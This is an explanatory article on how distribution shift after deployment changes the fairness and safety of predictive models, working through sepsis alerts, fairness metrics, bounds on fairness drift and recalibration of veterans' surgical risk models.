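# How distribution shift after deployment affects the fairness and safety of model decisions

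## Distribution shift, and how fairness and safety are measured

A predictive model learns from people whose outcomes are on record, then estimates outcomes for people whose outcomes are not yet known. *Distribution shift* is any difference between the data that developers built the model on and the data it receives in use. It can arise because time passes, a model moves to a new hospital, or patients use a tool meant for doctors. Many such differences are harmless, but others make the model worse at its task and may affect some groups more than others. For example, a model can keep working well for men but begin to miss disease in women, even though its code has not changed.

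Fairness here concerns how a model's flags and errors are distributed across *subgroups*, which are parts of the population that share a trait, such as sex, race, age or nationality, or a combination of traits. Safety concerns the harm the errors cause, whoever suffers it. A model can be fair but unsafe if it makes harmful errors equally often in every subgroup.

### One risk score, from data to decision

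Sepsis is a runaway immune response to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, which supplies electronic health records, released a new version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022 and says 731 hospitals were using it in August 2025. The model is trained on past patients' hospital records, each labeled with whether the patient went on to develop sepsis. A hospital can then fine-tune the model, which means adjusting it using records of its own past patients. In use, the model scores every patient in the emergency department or on a ward from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. When a score is above the threshold the hospital has chosen, a nurse or doctor receives an alert and decides whether to order tests, start antibiotics or carry on as before.

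Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, evaluated the model on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems. Catching 60% of sepsis cases required an alert threshold of 14 at the University of Michigan, 29 at Oregon Health & Science University, 35 at MetroHealth in Cleveland and 37 at Emory in Atlanta. At those thresholds, a score of 20 would trigger an alert in Michigan but not at the other three, even though every site had tuned the model to its own patients. Sepsis was about three times as common in Oregon (7.1% of encounters) as at MetroHealth (2.2%). The model's AUC, the chance that it ranks a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it, ranged from 0.82 in Michigan to 0.92 at MetroHealth.

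A sepsis model's performance therefore depends on where it is used. Wong and colleagues suspect that sepsis that begins in the hospital is harder to predict than sepsis that patients already have when they arrive, and that the two specialist referral centers, Michigan and Oregon, treat more complicated cases. *Evaluating deep learning sepsis prediction models in ICUs under distribution shift* lists other differences between hospitals, including how staff label cases and which protocols they follow.

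A model's performance can also decline over time, as *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* shows for a different sepsis model, trained on intensive-care admissions from 2008 to 2010. Among 100 patients admitted between 2017 and 2019, about 11 of whom have sepsis, the model would miss one more case and raise seven more false alarms than its performance on 2008–2010 admissions implied.

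The population can also change because different people turn up. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues point out in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that people with few or no symptoms may come in for tests after a celebrity's diagnosis, and that an urban hospital that buys rural practices also acquires their patients.

### Three kinds of shift

Write X for the inputs, Y for the outcome (1 if it happens, 0 if it does not) and A for the group a person belongs to. The joint distribution of the three gives the frequency of every combination. Leaving A aside for a moment, one can take the distribution apart in two ways:

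P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y | X) = P(Y) × P(X | Y)

P(Y | X) is the chance of the outcome for a person with given inputs, and P(X | Y) is the distribution of inputs among people with a given outcome. The kinds of shift differ in which distributions change and which stay the same.

In *covariate shift*, the distribution of inputs P(X) changes while P(Y | X) stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. Brightness and contrast change, but the definition of a pedestrian doesn't. The model was trained on few dark images.

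*Prevalence shift*, also called label shift or prior probability shift, is a change in P(Y), the share of people with the outcome, while P(X | Y) stays the same. For example, a larger share of patients in a waiting room have flu in January than in July, but those with flu have much the same symptoms in both months.

*Outcome shift*, or concept drift, is a change in P(Y | X), meaning that the same inputs now go with a different probability of the outcome. For example, a man with a given age, blood pressure and cholesterol history is less likely to have a heart attack if he takes statins, so a risk formula developed before statins were widely used will tend to overestimate risk. Sometimes only the recording of outcomes changes. Finlayson and colleagues note that recorded diagnoses of sepsis rose when hospital payments for it changed, which alters the link between symptoms and recorded outcome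 even though patients are no sicker.

Prevalence shift changes P(Y | X), as outcome shift does, but it changes the odds by the same factor for every input. If flu goes from 10% to 20% of patients, the odds of flu go from 1:9 to 1:4, a factor of 2.25, and by Bayes' rule every patient's odds rise by that factor, whatever their symptoms. Under outcome shift, the chance may rise for some inputs and fall for others.

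Any of these changes can affect one demographic group (A) but not another, which makes them a fairness concern. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, imagine a hospital that trains a model on data from 2019, after which a disease becomes much more common in one demographic group while its rate in the other stays the same. In symbols, P(Y | A) changes while P(X | Y, A) does not. The make-up of the population, P(A), can also change by itself, as when a clinic's patients grow older.

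Real shifts rarely fit a single type. Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, give the example of a new imaging device that produces different pictures and also reaches different patients, with some groups sicker than before and others healthier. They call such mixtures compound shifts. Terminology also varies. *Supervised Algorithmic Fairness in Distribution Shifts* (2024), a survey, uses "label shift" even when outcomes appear that were absent from the training data.

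### Fairness measures from a confusion matrix

A confusion matrix counts people by what the model did and what turned out to be true. The two matrices below use invented numbers, one for 1,000 older patients and the other for 1,000 younger patients. The disease is twice as common among the older patients.

| | Older patients | Younger patients |
|---|---|---|
| Disease, flagged | 160 | 80 |
| Disease, not flagged | 40 | 20 |
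| No disease, flagged | 80 | 90 |
| No disease, not flagged | 720 | 810 |
| True positive rate | 160/200 = 80% | 80/100 = 80% |
| False positive rate | 80/800 = 10% | 90/900 = 10% |
| Share flagged | 240/1,000 = 24% | 170/1,000 = 17% |
| Precision | 160/240 = 67% | 80/170 = 47% |

The *true positive rate* is the share of people with the disease whom the model flags, and the *false positive rate* is the share of people without it whom the model flags. *Precision* is the share of flagged people who have the disease.

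*Calibration* means that the predicted risks behind the flags match outcomes, so 10% of the people given a 10% risk should turn out to have the disease. Suppose this model gives everyone it flags the same risk. Of the 410 flagged patients, 240 have the disease, so a risk of 59% would be calibrated overall. It would still be too low for the flagged older patients, 67% of whom have the disease, and too high for the flagged younger patients, 47% of whom do.

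Three common definitions of fairness use different rows of the table. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) proposed *equalized odds*, which requires the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate in every group. The example satisfies this definition. *Demographic parity* requires the model to flag the same share of each group, and the example fails by seven points. *Predictive parity* requires flags to be correct equally often in every group, and the example fails by 20 points. A *fairness gap* is the difference between two groups on a chosen measure.

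Could a better designer have met all three? Not with this disease. Asiaee and Aryan write the share flagged in a group with outcome rate p as

share flagged = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. If those rates are equal across groups, the shares flagged differ by the difference in p times (TPR − FPR), which in the table is 10 points × 0.7, or 7 points. The difference disappears only if the disease is equally common in both groups, or if the model flags the sick and the healthy at the same rate, in which case it is useless.

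Predictive parity collides with equalized odds for a similar reason. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived the relation

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × TPR

Suppose flags must also be right 67% of the time for younger patients, and the model must still catch 80% of their cases. By the equation, their false positive rate must then be 4.4%. The rate for older patients is 10%, so healthy older patients would be more than twice as likely as healthy younger ones to be flagged wrongly.

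The background to that equation was a dispute over COMPAS, a score that estimates whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be labeled high-risk. Northpointe, the company behind the score, answered that the high-risk label was right about equally often for both groups. Both claims were correct, because 51% of Black and 39% of white defendants in the data reoffended, and when those rates differ, a label that is equally precise for both groups must have different error rates.

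Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved the corresponding result for scores. They considered three conditions: the score is calibrated within each group, people with the outcome have the same average score in both groups, and so do people without it. A score can meet all three only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal outcome rates. Even meeting them approximately requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal rates.

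Someone therefore has to choose which fairness measure to use. Hardt and colleagues object that demographic parity lets a lender select carefully in one group and carelessly in another, as long as it approves the same percentage of each. Chouldechova finds demographic parity hard to justify for predicting reoffending but well suited to hiring or admissions, where law or policy may require equal proportions. The choice matters more under distribution shift, because a model can still satisfy some of these measures after a shift that makes it fail others.

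The table also requires knowing the true outcome for everyone in it, which is often impossible. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) addresses this problem in credit, criminal justice and medicine, where outcomes are known only for people who were approved, released or tested. The sepsis study has a version of this problem. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as septic only if clinicians had ordered a culture and given antibiotics, so a patient whose sepsis no one suspected was recorded as not having it. If doctors overlook sepsis more often in one group, and the model overlooks the same patients, the true positive rate for that group will look better than it is.

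### What counts as unsafe

A flag causes harm only through what people do or fail to do next. The most obvious harms are missed cases and needless interventions.

UTICalc, a calculator that doctors use for feverish children under two, shows how a threshold trades missed infections against unnecessary catheters. If the estimated risk of a urinary tract infection reaches 2%, the tool recommends collecting urine with a catheter, which is uncomfortable for the child. If the risk reaches 5% once the urine results are in, it recommends antibiotics. *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models* (Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2022 version, at the 2% threshold, catches about 96% of infections and rules out infection in about 35% of the children who have none. Roughly 7% of feverish children under two who come to an emergency department have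 an infection. Among 1,000 such children, the tool would miss about 3 of 70 infections and recommend unnecessary catheters for about 600 children. Whoever set the 2% threshold judged a missed infection to be far worse than an unnecessary catheter.

Equal error rates do not guarantee equal outcomes for patients. The 2022 version dropped race as an input, and Anderson and colleagues found that this significantly narrowed the difference in true positive rates between Black children and others. Of the 112 Black children in their comparison, 27 gained a recommendation for a catheter and 7 lost one. Yet the difference between the groups in expected outcomes did not change significantly. That result depends on a model of doctors' decisions, with outcomes valued by what an insurer or patient might pay, so it is better evidence that fairness in error rates and fairness in outcomes can differ than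 of how much they differ.

False alarms also do harm indirectly, because staff stop heeding alerts. At the thresholds that caught 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients whom the sepsis model flagged had or developed sepsis. Looking just 12 hours ahead, clinicians would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one case. Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026), in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, interviewed 20 junior doctors in Australia about many kinds of alerts. Some no longer noticed them, and others recognized them by their color or title and dismissed them unread. The interviews do not measure how many patients were harmed, but dismissing alerts is common. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* cites override rates above 90% for medication alerts. Hospital managers may unintentionally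 make the problem worse. In *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, those responsible for quality and safety feared a missing alert more than an unnecessary one, while clinicians had come to override most alerts, appropriate or not. A rise in the false positive rate can therefore lead clinicians to miss a case even when the model flagged the patient correctly.

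Chatbots produce advice and have no decision threshold. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) had specialists rate 4,249 possible actions in 100 real cases that doctors had sent to a specialist for an opinion. Advice could be harmful because it recommended something inappropriate or left out something the patient needed. It carried a potential for severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, compared with 37% for doing nothing. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. These figures measure potential harm based on the specialists' ratings, since nobody treated a patient on the advice. When physicians altered details of a case that had no bearing on the right answer, every model did worse. This resembles a small covariate shift, since the same medical problem is described differently.

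### Gaps at launch and gaps that come later

A fairness gap in a deployed model may have nothing to do with shift. In *Emerging algorithmic bias*, Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) trained models on surgical patients from 2013 and tested them on other patients from the same year. The model for pneumonia after surgery already caught a smaller share of cases among women than among men, by about 18 percentage points. The data included few women, so the uncertainty ranged from 1 to 34 points.

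*Fairness drift* is a change in such a gap after deployment, in either direction. Let m₁ and m₂ be the values of some measure, say the true positive rate, in two groups. The gap is m₁ − m₂, and it follows that

change in the gap = change in m₁ − change in m₂

If the true positive rate falls from 80% to 70% among older patients and from 80% to 76% among younger ones, the gap between the groups (older minus younger) moves from zero to −6 points, because the rate fell 10 points in the older group and only 4 in the younger. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* calls this fairness drift, which it defines as "differential performance drift across subpopulations".

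The algebra is simple, but it helps prevent mistakes in interpreting the gap. Had both rates fallen by 10 points, the gap would have stayed at zero even though the model had become less safe for everybody. A gap can also close because results got worse for the better-served group, which helps no one.

Calculating how much a gap between groups changed after a shift requires a figure from before the shift. Schrouff and colleagues had one for a model that recognizes skin conditions. The largest difference in accuracy between age groups was 1.05 percentage points on American patients like those in its training data and 12.86 on patients from Colombia, so nearly all of the second gap appeared with the move to Colombian patients. However, the largest difference between any two groups can stay the same even when different groups are worst served. In the same paper, a model that predicts long stays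 in intensive care had a largest gap between age groups of about 7 points in both general and cardiac units, but patients aged 45 to 64 were among the worst served in the general units and among the best served in the cardiac ones. Detecting such a reversal requires naming the two groups in advance and keeping the sign of the difference between them.

Wong and colleagues checked the sepsis score's performance across subgroups, using data from the period right after each hospital switched the new model on. Performance varied with how common sepsis was in a group, and they saw no major departure from that pattern by age, sex, race or ethnicity. This gives later audits a baseline, but an incomplete one, because AUC measures how well the model ranks patients within a group and not how many of them clear a common threshold. Michigan and Oregon had similar AUCs of 0.82 and 0.85 but needed thresholds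 of 14 and 29 to catch the same share of cases. Two groups of patients within one hospital could differ in the same way without the subgroup check detecting it.

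## Why an unchanged model can become unfair

Suppose a hospital uses a model to flag patients who may have a disease, and 10% of patients in each of two groups, A and B, are sick. At first, the model flags 80% of the sick patients and 20% of the healthy ones in both groups, so equalized odds, demographic parity and predictive parity all hold. Even if nobody changes the model, it can become unfair later, and which measure fails depends on how the patients have changed.

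### When a disease becomes more common in one group

Let the disease spread in group B until 30% of its members have it, while group A stays at 10%. The sick in group B have the same symptoms and test results as the sick had before, and the same goes for the healthy, so this is a prevalence shift confined to one group. Per 1,000 patients, the counts are:

| | Group A, and group B before the shift | Group B after the shift |
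|---|---|---|
| Sick, flagged | 80 | 240 |
| Sick, missed | 20 | 60 |
| Healthy, flagged | 180 | 140 |
| Healthy, not flagged | 720 | 560 |
| Share flagged | 26% | 38% |
| Precision | 31% | 63% |

The formula for the share flagged, rearranged, shows the effect of prevalence:

share flagged = FPR + prevalence × (TPR − FPR) = 0.2 + 0.6 × prevalence

Each extra 10 points of prevalence therefore adds 6 points to the share flagged. Precision depends on prevalence as well:

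precision = prevalence × TPR / share flagged

In group B, precision rises from 0.08/0.26, or 31%, to 0.24/0.38, or 63%. The first 10-percentage-point increase in prevalence would raise precision by 19 points, to 50%, and the next would raise it by only 13.

The model still satisfies equalized odds, since it catches 80% of the sick and wrongly flags 20% of the healthy in both groups. But it now violates demographic parity by 12 percentage points and predictive parity by 32.

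A healthy person in group B still has a 20% risk of a false alarm, and a sick person still has an 80% chance of detection, so neither is worse off by these measures. If a flag leads to treatment, flagging more of group B is a sensible response to more disease. Equalizing the shares flagged in the two groups would mean missing more sick people in group B or flagging more healthy people in group A. But if a flag leads to an investigation, people may object to a 12-point difference whatever its cause. Amsterdam had to choose a fairness measure for its welfare fraud model, and under a shift like this one, whether an audit finds a problem depends on that choice.

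The shift also makes the model less safe, and a hospital that monitors only accuracy would not notice. For every 1,000 patients in group B, the model now misses 60 who are sick instead of 20, but it also raises 40 fewer false alarms, so total errors stay at 200 and accuracy stays at 80%. If the risk scores were calibrated before the shift, they are now too low for group B, where a patient with a score of 20% has a 49% chance of being sick.

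Asiaee and Aryan proved that a model that satisfies equalized odds will still satisfy it after any shift of this kind, however large. A fixed model's score depends only on the inputs and perhaps the group. If the inputs of sick people in group B have the same distribution as before, their scores do too, and the same fraction of these people scores above the threshold. The same reasoning applies to healthy people, so the AUC within each group also stays the same.

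Demographic parity survives only under a narrow condition. If it held before the shift, it holds afterwards only if

change in A's prevalence × (TPR − FPR in A) = change in B's prevalence × (TPR − FPR in B)

In the hospital, prevalence in group A would have to rise by 20 points as well. If the model separated sick from healthy less well in group A, with a TPR − FPR of 0.4 instead of 0.6, prevalence there would have to rise by 30 points. A useless model, which flags the sick and the healthy equally often in each group, always meets the condition. By Asiaee and Aryan's theorem, if prevalence changes in the same proportion in both groups, say by doubling, parity survives only if the groups also have the same false positive rate. Their remark that parity survives such a change leaves out this requirement.

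A similar but curved condition applies to predictive parity, and it is simpler in terms of odds. The odds that a flag is correct equal the odds of disease times TPR/FPR, so parity continues to hold only if the odds of disease change by the same factor in both groups. In group B they rose from 1:9 to 3:7, nearly a fourfold increase, while in group A they did not change.

Asiaee and Aryan's tests agree with the theorems. In simulated data, the equalized-odds gap stayed at about 3 points for every size of shift, while the demographic parity gap grew from near zero to more than 20. But the researchers made the data satisfy the assumption, so the tests check the algebra and cannot show how often real populations behave this way. The researchers also set a separate threshold for each group to restore demographic parity. In simulated data, this reduced the demographic parity gap from 10.6 points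 to 2.0 but increased the equalized-odds gap from 2.9 points to about 15.

To predict these gaps, a hospital must know the new prevalence in each group. It can estimate this without waiting for diagnoses by running the first formula backwards:

prevalence = (share flagged − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

If the model starts to flag 38% of group B, the estimate is 0.18/0.6, or 30%, which is correct only because the error rates have not changed.

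### When the sick patients are different

Put prevalence in group B back at 10%, and suppose its sick patients come in two kinds. Three quarters have typical symptoms, and the model catches 90% of them. The other quarter have atypical symptoms, and it catches 50%. Together that makes

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.8

which is the same true positive rate as in group A. Now reverse the mix, so that three quarters are atypical:

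0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.6

The model now violates equalized odds by 20 points, although it handles each kind of patient exactly as before. It was already weak on atypical patients at launch, but the group had too few of them to pull its rate below 80%.

This can be a pure covariate shift, for example if older patients are the atypical ones, one person in ten has the disease at every age, and group B grows older.

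The hospital's overall figures would barely move. If group B supplies 10% of all sick patients, then

overall true positive rate = 0.8 − 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.78

Out of 1,000 sick patients, the model now misses 220 instead of 200, so its detection rate falls from 80% to 78%. With 1,000 patients, chance alone can move an 80% rate by about 2.5 points in either direction, so this drop could be due to chance. But among the 100 sick patients in group B, the number detected falls from 80 to 60, which is much larger than chance would normally produce. Evaluators can see this drop only if they examine group B separately, which is why there are tests that identify the affected group.

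The backward formula for prevalence now gives a dangerously wrong answer. With a true positive rate of 0.6, the model flags 24% of group B, and the formula gives a prevalence of 0.04/0.6, or about 7%. The hospital would conclude that the disease had become rarer in group B, when the model had begun to miss more cases.

Choosing a model's inputs carefully may protect it against such changes. *Fairness Violations and Mitigation under Covariate Shift* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, 2021) bases this choice on a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. In its main example, a model predicts flu from a person's exposure to the virus, age group and temperature. Clinics differ in how they measure temperature (some rely on patients' own reports) and in how many children they see. In simulations, a model that used all three inputs became less accurate as the differences between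 clinics grew. Leaving out temperature kept accuracy stable but widened the equalized-odds gap, presumably because the predictions then depended more on age. Training the model without temperature under a fairness constraint kept accuracy stable and the gap small. When the clinics differed only slightly, however, this protection was unnecessary and made the model less accurate.

Singh and colleagues require that the chance of the outcome given the inputs be the same in the old and new populations. For equalized odds to still hold in the new population, they also require that the inputs have the same distribution in both populations among people who share a group and outcome. The aging of group B violates this second requirement for any input that differs between typical and atypical patients.

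Singh and colleagues then tried the method on kidney injury, using records of about 24,000 intensive-care patients. They removed half the women from the training data and deleted the result of one blood test for half the patients in the test data. In a model that did not use that blood test, the fairness constraint reduced the equalized-odds violation between women and men by 47% and lowered a measure of predictive performance by 0.8%. Both shifts were artificial, and the researchers note that their way of filling in the missing results may have affected the comparison.

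The method requires the designer to draw the graph and mark everything on it that might shift, which takes a good deal of knowledge about the future. For equalized odds, nobody can test the requirements without outcomes from the new population, and a hospital doesn't have those when it first uses a model. The method also excludes shifts in direct causes of the outcome other than group membership, because these can change the outcome in each group by any amount.

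An input unrelated to group membership at launch can also become linked to it later. Motta, Li and colleagues, in *Analysing the Impact of Data Distribution Shifts on Model Fairness*, built an example with 2,000 artificial loan records. At first, income and age are unrelated and approval depends only on income, so the model learns a weight of 9.3 for income and 0.01 for age. Applicants above and below 40 have similar incomes and get loans about equally often.

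Then older people become poorer, so that an applicant with an income of 70 is now 36 years old on average and one with an income of 30 is 44. The correct decision also starts to depend on age itself, which is an outcome shift on top of the change in the inputs. The old model becomes less accurate and less fair. It makes almost no use of age, but income is now a proxy for age. Retraining the model for accuracy gives age a weight of −3.5, which counts directly against older applicants. Motta and colleagues report that retraining for either accuracy or fairness made the other worse.

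### How far a gap can grow

A hospital cannot know exactly how its patients will change, but it may be able to say how much they could change. Chen, Raab and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift*, turn a limit on the shift into a limit on the fairness gap. For demographic parity between two groups under prevalence shift, the result is

new gap ≤ old gap + L(A) × |TPR − FPR in A| + L(B) × |TPR − FPR in B|

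where L is the most that prevalence can change in each group. If prevalence is fixed in group A and can change by up to 20 points in group B, the gap can grow by at most 0.2 × 0.6, or 12 points. That is exactly how much it grew in the hospital. If prevalence can change by 20 points in both groups, the cap is 24 points, even though the gap would stay at zero if both rose together. The formula ignores the direction of change, so, as Chen and colleagues note, it overstates the danger when both groups move the same way.

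The cap is higher for better models. A perfect model has a TPR − FPR of 1, so a 20-point rise in prevalence in one group opens a 20-point gap in flag rates between the groups. Chen and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between accuracy and how well a fairness guarantee transfers. The trade-off may be due more to demographic parity as a criterion than to accurate models, since a model that flags exactly the sick will always flag a larger share of the sicker group.

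Their cap for covariate shift depends on s, the share of a group that the model flags, and V, a measure of how much the mix of people in that group changes. V is the variance, across the original group, of the ratio of each kind of person's new share to their old share. Each group adds at most √(s × (1 − s) × V) to the gap. For a given V, this cap is largest when the model flags half the group, so a group near 50% is potentially the most sensitive.

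This cap can be very loose. When group B's patients grew older, typical patients became a third as common and atypical ones three times as common, which gives a V of 1.33. With 26% flagged at the start, the cap allows the demographic parity gap to grow by up to 51 points. It grew by 2 points, because the share flagged fell to 24%.

For the true positive rate alone, Chen and colleagues calculate the highest and lowest value each group could reach and take the largest possible difference between the groups. This gives a more useful limit in the hospital example, where the model catches between 50% and 90% of group B's sick patients, whatever the mix of typical and atypical cases. If group A's rate stays at 80%, the gap cannot exceed 30 percentage points.

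To use any of these caps, one must know which type of shift is coming and have a limit on its size in each group from another source, such as past changes in disease rates. A hospital that expects prevalence and the mix of patients to change together cannot simply add the two caps. Chen and colleagues say that such compound shifts require further information about the populations in between.

### Evidence from census and credit data

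Chen and colleagues compared their caps with real population changes, using about 1.6 million records from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey for 2014 to 2018. They trained simple models that used ten features, including age, education and occupation, to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. They tried many pairs of thresholds, one for women and one for men. Then they reused each state's 2014 model in the same state in 2018, or in a different state in the same year.

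They first checked what kind of shift had occurred. Over time within a state, the share of people with incomes above $50,000 changed more than the inputs did, so they applied the cap for prevalence shift. Between states, the inputs differed more, especially race, sex, working hours and type of employer, so they applied the caps for covariate shift.

For changes over time, the cap on growth in the demographic parity gap was higher than the actual growth but of the same order of magnitude. For differences between states, this cap was useful only for some combinations of thresholds, while the cap on the true positive rate held and was tightest for accurate models. In individual states, the 2014 model could become both less accurate and less equal between women and men by 2018. The test used real population changes but hypothetical decisions, so no one gained or lost anything because of the predictions.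 It shows that a fairness gap can change over four ordinary years, but it doesn't measure how much harm follows.

Evidence from lending is weaker. *Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift* (Shivogo, 2025) tracked differences between racial groups in a loan dataset covering 2015 to 2024. Default rates rose from about 15% to more than 23%. The demographic parity gap varied between about 1 and 3 points, and the gap in true positive rates varied between about 1 and 8 points, with the largest swings in 2020 and 2021.

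Those two years include a simulated recession, in which unemployment jumps from about 5% to more than 15%. Shivogo also retrained the models every year, so a change in the gap could come from the new model as well as from the new borrowers. The models detected very few defaults at the threshold he used, so a small number of people could change the gaps. The AUC stayed between 0.63 and 0.66. The study therefore illustrates, at most, how fairness can fluctuate while ranking performance looks steady.

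### Guarantees for a population that has not arrived yet

A designer can use a cap to see how unfair an existing model could become. They can also build a model so that its unfairness stays within a chosen limit. *Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift* (Giguere, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) gives a method for doing this when groups in the population grow or shrink but nothing changes within each group.

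The gap between groups A and B can change when the mix of patients within either group changes, even if the model performs as well as before on each kind of patient. For example, the model catches 90% of group B's younger sick patients and 50% of its older ones throughout, but as group B ages, the model catches a smaller share of its sick patients overall, which changes the gap between A and B. A change in the relative sizes of A and B does not by itself affect the gap, because each group's rate stays the same.

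Giguere and colleagues' Shifty algorithms look for a model that would remain fair under the new proportions. They guarantee this with high confidence, meaning that the designer sets a limit, such as 5%, on the probability that an unlucky sample of training data leads to an unfair model. The algorithms need no data from the new population, but they need the new proportions or a range for them, and the rates within each group must stay the same.

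Suppose the designer of the hospital's model tolerates a gap of 10 points and expects older patients to make up at most half of group B's sick. The model would barely pass if the known rates were exact, because group B's true positive rate would fall no lower than 70%. Rates estimated from a real sample would be uncertain, so the designer would need some margin. If older patients could make up three quarters of group B's sick, the model would fail, and the designer would need one that did better on older patients. The guarantee would not cover a rise in prevalence within an age group.

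Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026), in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, remove the need to know the new proportions by looking at how the overall share flagged depends on the size of one group. If a model flags 80% of one group and 40% of the other, the overall share falls in a straight line from 80% to 40% as the second group grows from none of the population to all of it. The slope of that line is the demographic parity gap. A model with no gap therefore flags the same overall share for every mix of the two groups.

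The same holds for the true positive rate, which is why the hospital's overall rate was 0.8 − 0.2 × 0.1. But this result offers limited protection. As Taturyan and colleagues acknowledge, requiring stability over every possible mix is the same as imposing an ordinary fairness constraint. (They then develop a version that limits the average variation instead.) For demographic parity, they also assume that inputs and outcomes within each group keep the same distribution, so the result would cover neither of the hospital's shifts.

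The method in *From Fragile to Certified* (Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi, 2025) does cover the aging of group B. The paper first shows that, even without any shift, a fixed model's measured fairness varied widely across repeated samples of 1,000 records from standard datasets. Its audit therefore reports the largest fairness gap that could occur in any population within a set distance of the data. This distance is roughly how far people's inputs would have to move, on average, to turn one population into the other.

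The audit keeps each person's group and outcome fixed, so group sizes and prevalence cannot change. It covers changes in how sick people look in the data, but not an increase in how many people fall sick. The auditor must trust the recorded outcomes and groups and decide how large a distance to allow for.

That decision is hardest for small groups, because the method averages the movement over everyone. If group B makes up 10% of the hospital's patients and a tenth of the group is sick, its sick members are 1% of all patients. An allowance of 1% of the distance between a typical and an atypical patient could then make every one of them atypical. The model would catch only half of them, creating a 30-point gap from a change that looks negligible for the hospital as a whole.

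## Surgical risk models in US veterans' hospitals, 2013 to 2023

These caps and guarantees all depend on a forecast of how a population will change. Davis and colleagues examined how ten years of change that nobody had forecast affected three surgical risk models. Their records came from the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), whose hospitals treat veterans in all 50 states. For every quarter, they compared each model's performance between women and men, and between Black and White patients.

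### Three models built on one year of surgery

The models follow the design of the American College of Surgeons' universal risk calculator, which surgeons and patients have used for more than ten years to discuss the risks of an operation. The calculator estimates the risk of 13 complications from information available before surgery, such as the planned procedure and the patient's other illnesses. Davis and colleagues rebuilt its predictions of death, unplanned readmission to hospital and pneumonia, each within 30 days. Their models are random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. The models do not use race or ethnicity as inputs.

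The data cover 1,739,666 surgical cases. The researchers built and first tested the models on the 172,345 cases from 2013, then followed them through 1,567,321 more, up to September 2023. Each model had a single threshold for all patients, set where the average of the true positive rate and the share of uncomplicated cases left unflagged was highest. On 2013 cases held back from training, the models performed as follows:

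| | Death | Readmission | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases with the outcome, 2013 | 1.1% | 9.3% | 2.3% |
| Threshold for a flag | 3.8% | 8.8% | 3.7% |
| True positive rate | 81.8% | 69.4% | 72.2% |
| False positive rate | 22.5% | 32.2% | 19.0% |
| Precision | 3.7% | 18.1% | 8.2% |
| Accuracy | 77.6% | 68.0% | 80.8% |
| Accuracy, women minus men | +12.5 points | +9.6 points | +9.0 points |
| True positive rate, women minus men | +8.6 points | −13.8 points | −17.9 points |

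The last two rows seem to contradict each other. For readmission and pneumonia, the models were right more often for women but caught a smaller share of women's complications. (For death, the difference in true positive rates is too uncertain to interpret.) The reason is that accuracy depends mostly on patients who have no complication:

accuracy = prevalence × TPR + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − FPR)

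Only 2.3% of patients developed pneumonia, so a model that flagged nobody would be right 97.7% of the time. When a complication is this rare, a gap in accuracy is essentially a gap in false alarms and barely reflects missed cases.

Women's share of surgical cases rose from 7.6% in 2013 to 11.5% in 2023. Kidney failure was recorded in 11.5% of cases in 2013 and in 14.6% over the following ten years. The readmission rate fell from 9.3% to 7.3% even though patients looked sicker in their records, which suggests an outcome shift in addition to the change in inputs. The death rate stayed near 1% and the pneumonia rate near 2%.

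### How the updating worked

Davis and colleagues ran a copy of each model alongside the original and updated the copy whenever its calibration got worse. They started with a calibration curve, which gives the observed frequency of a complication at each level of predicted risk. They adjusted the curve slightly as new results came in, so that it always described recent patients.

A drift detector then tracked the errors, measured as the distance between the predictions and the curve. It compared newer errors with older ones and raised an alarm only if the errors had grown by more than chance would explain. It also supplied a window of recent cases with the alarm, which the researchers used to calculate the update.

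Finally, a statistical test chose the mildest change that would do. It could leave the model alone or adjust its risks by the formula

log(new odds) = a + b × log(old odds)

An intercept correction changes only the intercept, a, and so multiplies every patient's predicted odds by the same factor. A linear recalibration also changes the slope, b, and a flexible recalibration replaces the straight line with a curve. Each method applies a single formula to all patients. Over ten years, the readmission model was recalibrated six times, the pneumonia model four times and the mortality model twice. Four of these twelve recalibrations took place in 2020, when the pandemic disrupted outcome rates.

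If an update of this kind keeps patients' scores in the same order, applying it with a fixed threshold for flags has the same effect as moving the threshold on the original scores. Suppose an update cuts everyone's predicted odds of readmission by a quarter. A patient then reaches the 8.8% threshold only if their original predicted risk was at least 11.4%, so the update removes the flags of everyone who was between 8.8% and 11.4%. If that band contains 10% of the men without a readmission and 4% of the women without one, the false positive rate falls by 10 percentage points for men and 4 for women. The gap between them changes by 6 points, even though the update did not use patients' sex.

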